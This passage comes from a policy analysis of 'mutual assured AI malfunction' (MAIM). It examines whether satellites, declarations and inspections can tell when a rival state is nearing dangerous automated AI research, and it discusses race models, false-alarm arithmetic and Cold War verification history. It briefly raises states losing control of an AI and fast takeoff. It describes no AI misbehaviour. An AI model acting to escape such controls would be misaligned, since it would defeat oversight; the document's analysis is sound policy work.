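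Even the size of a campus is hard to judge near the line. Suppose the line is 1,000 MW of IT power and errors in the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An 800 MW campus would then appear over the line about one time in five, and a 1,250 MW campus would appear under it just as often. With no other evidence, a state that wanted to be 90 percent sure a campus was over the line would have to wait until its estimate reached 1,400 MW. A campus growing at Colossus 2's average rate over its first eight months would take about four and a half months to add the extra 400 MW.

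Power use is also an uneven measure of the two rivals' computing capacity, because Huawei's chips at Horinger do less than half as much computing per megawatt as the chips at Colossus 2.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line instead at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a recursion to take months and to be "discernible and disruptable". MIRI objects that this is as late as a red line could be. A company might legitimately use AI systems to write software one week and have them redesign themselves the next, which may leave a rival too little time to notice and respond. A state could also approach the line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

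METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recently investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which bears on this dispute. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speedup.

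Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold rather like Hendrycks's red line, though much milder. It applies when the company observes or expects progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Early in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

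So people disagreed about which side of the line a company was on even though they had far better access than any foreign government is likely to have, and METR's interval is wide enough to allow either answer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A full recursion would be a larger change and perhaps easier to recognize, but it could begin with the same gradual increase, and a satellite picture of the data centers involved would look the same before and after.

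Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid to find out. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries, which have never defined exactly what would make them shoot. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

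Both examples show that a vague threat can restrain a rival. But everyone can see a blackout or a jet over the border, so the only uncertainty is how the other side will respond. With automated research, the threatening state may not know that anything has happened, and keeping its threat vague doesn't help it decide when to act.

### The circularity objection

MIRI's most awkward objection for MAIM is that the threat of sabotage depends on the inspections it is meant to secure. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, that threat gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, the state can't tell whether its rival has crossed the line that would justify sabotage.

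Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this directly, but they argue that deterrence can begin with what states can do alone and grow into a system of international verification. They write that states won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that a rival's leverage over their AI projects would be one.

Neither side discusses how satellites could partly break the circle. A state can see the size of a large campus without permission, so it could demand inspections of every campus above a certain size before knowing what the chips were doing. But it would then be threatening many harmless sites. MIRI also anticipates this problem, concluding that states would have to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which it calls seemingly unprecedented, and that the targets would have reason to resist what amounts to blackmail.

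### How many alarms would be false

AI Frontiers describes how a false alarm could arise. The United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Officials in Washington then set sabotage plans in motion. In the opposite error, American agencies miss a powerful new model design and do nothing.

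As in a search for hidden data centers, false alarms can outnumber real ones even when the evidence is fairly good. Take 100 suspect sites, about as many as Epoch AI's database holds, and suppose that 5 percent are dangerous. The evidence flags 80 percent of the dangerous sites and 20 percent of the rest:

- Dangerous sites flagged: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- Harmless sites flagged: 95 × 0.20 = 19
- Chance that a flagged site is dangerous: 4 ÷ (4 + 19) = 17 percent

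One dangerous site would go undetected. The 80 and 20 percent rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how accurately outside evidence can be used to identify dangerous AI projects. They are probably optimistic for satellites alone.

More evidence helps if it is independent. With a second independent source that has the same error rates, the chance that a site flagged by both is dangerous would rise to 46 percent, although both would flag only about three of the five dangerous sites. Most signs that an outsider can collect aren't independent. Turning fans, vapor and warm cooling units all show that a data center is running, and observing all three reveals little more about its purpose than observing one. To be 90 percent sure that a flagged site is dangerous, a state using a single source that catches 80 percent of dangerous sites would need a false alarm rate below 0.5 percent.

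A frightened government might attack a flagged site even if the chance that it was dangerous was only 17 percent. In the example, attacking every flagged site would mean hitting almost five harmless sites for every dangerous one. That could still be rational if the government thought missing a dangerous site was more than five times as bad as attacking a harmless one, including any retaliation. AI Frontiers argues that a state in this position would regard a miss as a threat to its existence. Its rival would know that and might strike first. Poor evidence could therefore make an attack more likely, since neither government could rule out the worst case.

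Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American research organization, had raised much the same concern soon after the paper appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they wrote that each side would scrutinize the other's AI development with an intensity close to paranoia, and they warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. MAIM at least adds agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines, and inspections.

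How good that answer is depends on what governments would do without MAIM. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a decisive moment soon. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, announcing a doctrine of sabotage would create a danger that doesn't yet exist. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. If they do change, states would be better off having agreed on the steps beforehand.

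A 17 percent chance is a terrible basis for an attack, but it easily justifies first steps such as buying more images, asking the rival for an explanation, or requesting a visit. A mistaken question does little harm, so a MAIM regime that began with these steps could work despite many false alarms, but escalating further on the same evidence would be dangerous.

### Buildings take a year and models improve in months

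METR measures AI progress partly by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The next table compares this with how much warning construction gave at three known sites. The last column shows how much time horizons would grow over that period if the trend held.

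| First sign | Site | Warning (days) | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chillers in place | Colossus 2 | 41 | 1.3 times |
| Chillers in place | VNET Ulanqab | 146 | 2.5 times |
| Land clearing | VNET Ulanqab | 463 | 19 times |
| Land clearing | Amazon Madison | 630 | 54 times |

A year or more of warning is a long time in construction but a short time in politics, and it spans several generations of AI models. An analyst who sees a field being cleared can estimate fairly well how much power the campus will have when it opens, but can only forecast what the AI there will be able to do.

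Time horizons may exaggerate the pace of AI progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the doubling time, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies. Even if the true doubling time were twice as long, horizons would grow about fourfold between land clearing and operation at Ulanqab.

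A bigger difficulty for MAIM is that a company can train or run an improved model in an existing building, on chips it installed a year ago. A rival could therefore cross a capability red line with no visible change at a site that satellites have watched for years. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. All four of the open-land sites with known dates took more than a year to go from clearing to first operation. If her extrapolation proved roughly right, the important data centers would already be standing, and watching for construction would give no warning.

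Much of the debate about MAIM concerns how long a recursion would last. MIRI notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion could happen too quickly for any response, and AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time to intervene.

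How long a recursion takes matters a great deal for whether spies could detect it in time, but very little for satellite monitoring. An observer who got one usable Sentinel-2 picture every ten days would collect 18 pictures in six months, all showing the same running building. An informant or an intercepted message might reveal a six-month recursion in its second month, but a six-day one only after it had ended.

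### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney identified seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and concluded that MAIM lacks four of them: an unmistakable trigger, a clear view of the threat as it approaches, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They found the other three doubtful. The ability to retaliate might not survive a first strike, retaliation might not work, and states might lose control of the AI, whereas they are unlikely to lose control of a warhead.

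Two defenders of the proposal replied in comments beneath the article. One repeated, in nearly the same words Hendrycks has used elsewhere, that a fleet of AI systems doing automated research is a red line and that states can refine such lines through talks. The other objected that Wildeford and Delaney had misunderstood what retaliation means in MAIM. According to this commenter, states threaten to disrupt a project before it succeeds, rather than having AI systems attack each other, and sabotaging a rival's project doesn't generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours.

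That is a good reply to the points about attribution and surviving a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a company or state that fears sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. But by describing MAIM as preemption, its defenders make the visibility problem worse. A state under nuclear attack responds to missiles its radars have detected, whereas under MAIM a state would have to act on a forecast of what another country's software might soon be able to do.

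The second commenter conceded that limited visibility and uncertainty about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD. The commenter thought that neither was a problem yet, because AI companies had terrible security and there were few frontier data centers, but that states would eventually have to deal with both. The point about data centers is already outdated, since Epoch AI's database now lists 99 sites, though far fewer are large enough for a leading training run.

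The same commenter suggested that states might deliberately keep their computing centralized and disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing. A state could also threaten any project that tried to build a large underground data center. This threat has some appeal because excavation, new vents and power lines are at least physical signs, but it would work poorly against an operator who reused an existing mine.

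Critics also doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay. In the tabletop exercises described in its essay, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both sides kept going at a slower pace. The essay notes that the sample is small but reports no case in which sabotage stopped AI development.

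Rehman and colleagues add that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI program as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone. By tying threats to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, states could push a determined rival toward safer ones. The rival would also have to spend resources protecting its projects, and it would reveal its intentions if it ignored every warning.

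If MIRI is right that sabotage only delays a rival, monitoring would have to continue indefinitely. After each disruption, the state would have to find out how much capacity its rival had lost, how quickly it was recovering and where it had moved the rest. This search can be much harder than the first because the operator now knows it is being watched, as India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests suggest. Those preparations followed an American warning based on satellite pictures.

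Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives that rely on resilience. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also invest in intelligence about the other and make its own systems harder to disable, partly by hiding and dispersing them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. These proposals remove the need to decide when a rival has crossed a line. But if both countries adopted Mazarr's plan, each one's concealment would undermine the other's intelligence gathering.

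### The odds that MAIM happens

Delaney has put numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the state that might resort to sabotage:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70 percent
- If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage: about 60 percent
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60 percent
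- All three: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = about 25 percent

Delaney calls the 25 percent the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance should be at least 42 percent, because the sabotage step already includes a six-month delay. The 25 percent is better read as the chance that this delay happens and the United States also gives up on developing superintelligence alone.

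The figures are one researcher's judgment, and the product would fall to 15 percent if each probability were ten points lower or rise to 39 percent if each were ten points higher. The exercise is still useful because it separates questions that others in the debate tend to treat as one.

Better monitoring of data centers would probably change Delaney's numbers very little. He expects China to follow American progress mainly through espionage, helped by weak security at American companies. His main doubts about the 70 percent figure are about interpretation, which better monitoring wouldn't settle. Influential people in China appear more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, and predicting the effects of a new technology is harder than tracking its development.

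Monitoring matters more for whether a MAIM regime would last. Delaney argues that unless each side is confident that the other is complying, both will be tempted to make a secret attempt first. He therefore recommends verification research to both supporters and opponents of MAIM. His other advice depends on a country's goal. If it wanted MAIM to work, it would build data centers in remote places and stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could observe them. If it wanted to race, it would protect and scatter its computing capacity.

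### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI proposes moving the red line back to something outsiders can see, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing capacity in data centers. A state would then act against the means of developing advanced AI, long before anyone had to assess a model. MIRI acknowledges that this would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay some of its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that states may need earlier lines with wider safety margins, but expect transparency measures to make those possible.

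An early line removes the hardest step in the false-alarm calculation. If states forbid campuses above 1,000 MW, any such campus is a violation whatever its chips are doing, and most of the remaining errors concern sites close to the limit. But if only 5 percent of large campuses are dangerous, the rule also bans the harmless 95 percent, including many that mainly serve customers. States would accept that loss deliberately, which is safer than attacking harmless sites by mistake, but companies and their customers would still bear it.

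It may already be too late to set a limit on large campuses. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 and New Carlisle each exceed 1,000 MW of IT power, while Huawei's running buildings at Horinger total 170 MW. Under a 1,000 MW limit, the United States would have to shrink or exempt its largest sites, while China would give up only plans. A 2,000 MW limit would spare every known site running today, but it would allow a large increase in computing capacity before it restrained anyone.

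A fixed limit in megawatts also becomes looser over time. AI hardware gets about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so after two years a campus using the same power could do nearly twice as much computing. States could lower the limit every year or set it in H100e, but outsiders estimate H100e less accurately than megawatts. Companies could also keep each campus under the limit by spreading the computing across several linked campuses. Microsoft already links its Fairwater sites. The rule would then have to cover connected sites or a national total, and satellites cannot measure either well.

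Drawing the line at chip production avoids some of these problems, because every hidden or scattered data center needs chips, and a new chip factory is about as easy to see from orbit as a data center. The factory's output is harder to see, because a factory that keeps making ordinary chips could shift some of its capacity to AI chips without changing its appearance. A limit on production also wouldn't affect the roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist. If those are enough for a recursion, this line would come too late as well.

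Choosing the limit would also be difficult. Based on Epoch AI's production forecasts for 2026, a freeze at current rates would preserve Nvidia's advantage over Huawei of about 26 to 1, which China would be very unlikely to accept. An equal limit for both countries would eliminate nearly all of the United States' lead.

Campus size remains the red line that outsiders can check best, and it suits a demand for inspection much better than a threat of sabotage. A state that asks to visit every campus above 500 MW can be wrong about most of them without doing much harm. It could set that limit well below the size it fears, to leave room for errors in its estimates and for a few months of construction while the two governments argue about the visit.

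## Whether seeing a rival's data centers calms a race or speeds it

Watching a rival's data centers can calm a race or speed it up before anyone issues a threat or asks for an inspection. A government that can see how much its rival has built doesn't have to plan for the worst it can imagine, and is less likely to be surprised. But it may also discover that the rival is close behind, and start to hurry.

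The case for monitoring is strongest when states would otherwise rely on rumor. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the belief alone that an adversary is months away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all human mental work, could destabilize the international order. Counting a rival's data centers can dispel some of those rumors. But a map of a rival's largest campuses also identifies targets for the kind of sabotage envisaged under MAIM, and a state that knows others have such a map has a reason to hide its next site. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy anyway, so a faster race would probably also be harder to monitor.

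### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model makes four main assumptions:

- Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score always wins.
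- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety. Otherwise there is a disaster that hurts everyone equally.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity". If enmity is 0.8, a rival's success is worth 0.2.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 0.8, and both know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chose a safety of 0.75, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.55, for an expected payoff of about 0.55. Letting the leader win would give it only (1 − 0.8) × 0.75 = 0.15. So the laggard reduces its safety, and the leader has to do the same. They stop when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.25, because the laggard would then have to go down to 0.05 to win, and letting the leader win gives it the same payoff of 0.05.

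Two formulas give the leader's safety in any two-team race, up to a maximum of 1:

- If both capabilities are known: gap ÷ enmity
- If each team knows only its own capability: leader's capability ÷ (1 + enmity)

In the second case, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes more risks. The table applies both formulas to two races.

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both are known |
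|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 17% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 0% |

Revealing the capabilities makes the close race far more dangerous, but it makes the lopsided race safe because the leader learns that it has nothing to fear. At an enmity of 0.8, revealing them makes the race safer when the gap is more than 44 percent of the leader's capability, provided the leader would otherwise have skimped on safety. At an enmity of 0.2, a gap of 17 percent is enough.

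Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information increases the danger, which slightly overstates their results. In their model, the race is always safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but a government that has just spent billions on chips can hardly avoid knowing something about its own. It is more useful to compare teams that know only their own capability with teams that know everyone's. Which is safer depends on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At an enmity of 0.8, if capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average risk is 59 percent when teams know everyone's capability and 63 percent when they know only their own. If capabilities range from 0 to 3, so that skill matters more, the risks are 24 percent and 12 percent respectively.

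### Adding luck, and letting rivals respond

In a real race, the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalized the model by adding "decisiveness", which measures how reliably the higher score wins. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77 percent at 6, and 98 percent at 20.

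When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. In a worked example with an enmity of 0.9, open information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. If so, visibility helps most early. In 2023, they could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Developers now have a much clearer idea of how to turn computing capacity into better models, so by the same reasoning there is more cause for concern.

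A large gap between rivals may not calm a race if they are hostile enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyzes when a state deploys a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from doing so unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier model by Stafford and others, a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

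The models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu let each side choose its safety only once. If rivals can respond to each other over time, visibility can also help them enforce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm holds back because the other would start racing if it saw a breach. If new capabilities stay hidden for a while, a cheater can build a lead before its rival reacts. Suppose the agreed pace is half of full speed and a breach stays hidden for six months. The cheater then gains a lasting lead worth three months of full-speed work.

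In this model, restraint fails if the risk of disaster is low and can survive if the risk is high enough, regardless of how long it takes to detect a rival's advance. At intermediate risk, restraint survives only if the detection delay is short. Satellites shorten the delay for a new campus, but not for a new model trained at an existing one.

Better monitoring can also backfire before it helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops developing can't start again, and each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe only once detection is faster still.

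Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects a similar problem at the end of a race. Reliable monitoring lets a leader slow down while its rival is years away. Once monitoring shows that the rival is nearly ready, the state that is behind may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. Tan doesn't derive this argument from the paper's equations, but it fits the close race in the table.

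In an illustrative scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying. If the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from secretly advancing would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Most of this work suggests that races are more dangerous when they are close, which is also when satellites are least informative. Satellites can show that one country has ten times as much computing capacity as another, but the estimates are too rough to show which of two similar programs is ahead.

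### The missile gap

The best historical test of these ideas began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". An official American estimate projected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the resulting "missile gap".

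The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that analysts compared planned U.S. missiles with estimates of what the Soviet Union might have later, rather than comparing existing forces. In April 1960 a group of analysts reported that they could find only one operational Soviet ICBM site, but the alarm continued.

Photographs from American Corona satellites settled the question of the missile gap. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined the photographs themselves in January 1961. Gilpatric had firmly believed in the gap, but the photographs showed no Soviet launchers, which were large enough to spot easily. By September the official estimate of Soviet missiles had fallen to at most 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual numbers at 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

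They use the episode as an example of private information making a race worse. The United States thought it was behind and rushed to match missiles the Soviet Union didn't have. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by revealing its true strength, although it had little reason to disclose that it had only four missiles while it was bluffing over Berlin. They use Sputnik as an example of revealed information speeding up a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program a low priority until the launch showed everyone that the Soviet Union was ahead. The United States launched its first satellite four months later.

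The photographs ended the scare, but the arms race continued. The United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. An American estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet Union at 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963. Contrary to the simple model, the United States kept building after learning it was far ahead, because weapons programs were already under way and American leaders wanted to keep their lead.

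How the government used its knowledge also mattered. On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric announced American superiority in a speech that Kennedy had approved, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric later told WGBH that the speech was meant to reassure allies and show Khrushchev that the United States didn't feel weak.

A year later Khrushchev was shipping missiles to Cuba. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes this as a gamble to even the strategic balance. If so, he was responding to the exposure of how far behind the Soviet Union was. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts more weight on his belief that Kennedy was weak. Both motives may have played a part, and nobody can say whether he would have acted differently without the speech. Still, the case suggests that a rival who is shown to be far behind may not accept it.

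Counting launchers came close to measuring the threat because each launcher was part of a weapon. The analogy to AI is weakest here, because a count of data centers leaves out the quality of the models, and a side that is behind can do more with fewer chips if it has better methods. The analogy is much closer in how the error arose. An analyst who compares operating American campuses with all the capacity planned at Ulanqab repeats the mistake of the late 1950s.

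### Iraq's trucks

Satellite images helped to support a false belief before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas Corona had corrected one. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the United Nations Security Council pictures of bunkers at Taji and identified a truck beside them as a decontamination vehicle, a sign of chemical weapons. Nine days later, chief UN inspector Hans Blix told the Council that the movement of munitions at one site Powell had shown could just as easily have been routine. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

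In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the failure. It found that analysts had relied heavily on the presence of certain tanker trucks, which also had ordinary uses. They had also seen a rise in activity at suspected sites without allowing for how much more often satellites were photographing those sites, which may have accounted for some of the increase.

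The same mistake is easy to make with data centers. In little more than a year, Epoch AI's database tripled the share of the world's AI computing capacity that it covers. That alone would have tripled the known capacity, even if nobody had installed a chip. If researchers now searched harder for Chinese sites, the number of known sites would rise sharply, and a worried reader could mistake the increase for a surge in construction.

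The comparison with Iraq applies much better to a site's purpose than to its size, since the heat of a large data center is hard to hide, while a chemical weapon fits in a truck. A secret training run would need chillers, roughly as chemical weapons would have needed the tanker trucks, but many harmless activities need them too. An analyst who already believes that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence can therefore take the chillers at any data center as confirmation.

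### One gap, read in Washington and Beijing

The measured computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus is less than 6 percent that of Colossus 2. An American reader could conclude from this gap that the United States has time to slow down, or that its policies are working and it should press its advantage. The second conclusion is much more common in public debate.

In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that, even on assumptions generous to Huawei, the company's yearly output of computing capacity would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. He took this as evidence that American export controls work and should remain. The Trump administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, partly because it was concerned that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire replied that three million H200s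 would give China more computing capacity in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until at least 2028.

By contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of China in 2025, "We're very, very close." He lobbied President Trump the same year to allow chip sales there. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) show that the gap between individual chips has narrowed. The best Western chip had about ten times the performance of the best Chinese one in 2018 and three times in 2025. But Chinese factories couldn't make enough chips, and the software for them was poor. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

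People can cite accurate figures that make the race look close or distant, depending on whether they measure a chip's performance or an industry's output. Better satellite images would help settle the output figure, but people could still cite chip performance instead.

Arguments for restraint usually start from the risks of AI rather than the size of the American lead. Gan comes closest to connecting the two. His calculation implies that a leader can pause for longer than its lead suggests, because a follower that depends on copying slows down as it catches up. He also finds that a leader that keeps progressing more slowly than the follower can through its own research will eventually be overtaken, unless it finishes first. But his scenario assumes a six-month lead, and nobody can measure the actual lead from satellite images.

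A Chinese reader would attribute the same gap partly to American policy. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing capacity as its biggest constraint. The obvious response is to make, import or rent more chips and use them more efficiently, as Chinese companies are already doing. Giving up, as a laggard does in the lopsided race, would make sense only if China could accept the outcome.

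*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains why evidence of a wide lead might not calm a race. A state that can't keep pace may try to disrupt its rival's program instead, an option that the race models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu leave out. Chinese strategists also stress "asymmetric strategic stability", in which a weaker power is safe as long as both sides remain vulnerable to each other. Someone with that view could take a wide and growing American lead as a sign that this safety will soon end. An American official who published the figures to show that there is no need to race might therefore alarm Beijing.

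### Who sees, and who else knows

In models with open information, each side sees the other equally well. During the missile gap, however, the weaker side was better informed. Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had and could read about American programs in the newspapers, while American officials were guessing about Soviet missiles. This one-sided visibility did nothing to calm the United States, which had the money to overreact.

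Today, too, much more is public about American sites than about Chinese ones. If China is far behind in computing capacity, better information about Chinese sites would probably calm Americans more than better information about American sites would calm people in China. But China may not want to provide that information, because it would confirm a weakness and show where the export controls hurt most.

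It also matters whether a government learns of a rival's data center privately or from the news. In October 1962, Kennedy had seven days between learning of the missiles in Cuba and announcing them. According to an account on the Federation of American Scientists website, several dozen officials used that week to work out a response in complete secrecy. If a commercial satellite company had published the pictures on the first day, he would have had to respond while Congress and the press demanded action. A government that finds an unexpected Chinese campus today can't count on a week of secrecy, because Epoch AI or a journalist may be looking at the same images.

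A great advantage of publication is that others can correct a false claim quickly. Top American officials did not publicly rebut Khrushchev's boast about missiles for more than three years, while Epoch AI challenged Elon Musk's gigawatt claim about Colossus 2 within two days. That speed depended on months of earlier work on a well-documented American site. A similar boast about a new campus in Inner Mongolia would probably take longer to correct, and American officials might act on it in the meantime.

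## Combining satellites with declarations and inspections

States that monitor each other's data centers can also agree to make that monitoring easier, or to let each other inspect the sites from inside. The United States and the Soviet Union did both with nuclear weapons, but took fifteen years to move from easier monitoring to inspections.

### From satellites alone to inspections

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Neither allowed inspections, but each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, or deliberately conceal anything to defeat them. That was enough for large fixed objects such as silos and radars, which satellites could count.

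Satellite imagery has not always been enough to settle what an object was for. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow a missile-warning radar. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. A dispute over whether a data hall trains models or serves customers could easily remain unresolved for years too.

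The promise not to conceal also had an exception that would matter for AI, which was that neither country had to change its current construction practices. Many Chinese substations are indoors, and Amazon's standard halls have no obvious fans outside. A similar clause would permit both but prohibit putting false roofs over cooling towers, although a builder could say the roofs were there to reduce noise.

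Later treaties covered things that satellites can't count. One missile can carry one warhead or ten, and a picture of a closed silo doesn't show how many it carries. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned weapons that crews could hide from satellites by driving them into a garage. Under that treaty and the START treaties that followed, each country reported the number, types and locations of its weapons, then checked the other's report with satellites and on-site inspections. According to Baker, the inspectors mostly made simple measurements.

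One provision of the 1987 treaty used declarations to make satellite monitoring easier. For up to three years, either side could ask the other six times a year to open the roofs over its long-range mobile missiles within six hours and leave the missiles in the open. A data center operator could similarly shut down a hall at an agreed time while a thermal satellite passed. A drop in heat would be good evidence that the hall had been running, though not of what it had been computing.

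The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, starts with each state's declaration of how much material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare the buildings with the declared layout and keep the sites under surveillance. As Wasil and colleagues point out, the agency also uses satellite images to evaluate what states report and to plan inspections. If an image shows an extension that isn't in the declared layout, inspectors know to ask about it.

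The IAEA depends partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, because those agencies have far more satellites and spies than it does. This dependence would be a bigger problem for an AI agency, because the United States and China would be its best sources of tips about each other's sites, and each would suspect the other's motives. Commercial satellite images would help, because the agency could buy them itself.

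### Which claims need access

Wasil and colleagues sort their ten verification methods by whose cooperation they need.

| Class | Methods | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Little or none from the suspected state |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | The suspected state's permission |
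| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking, automatic reports from chips | Rules that chip manufacturers follow |

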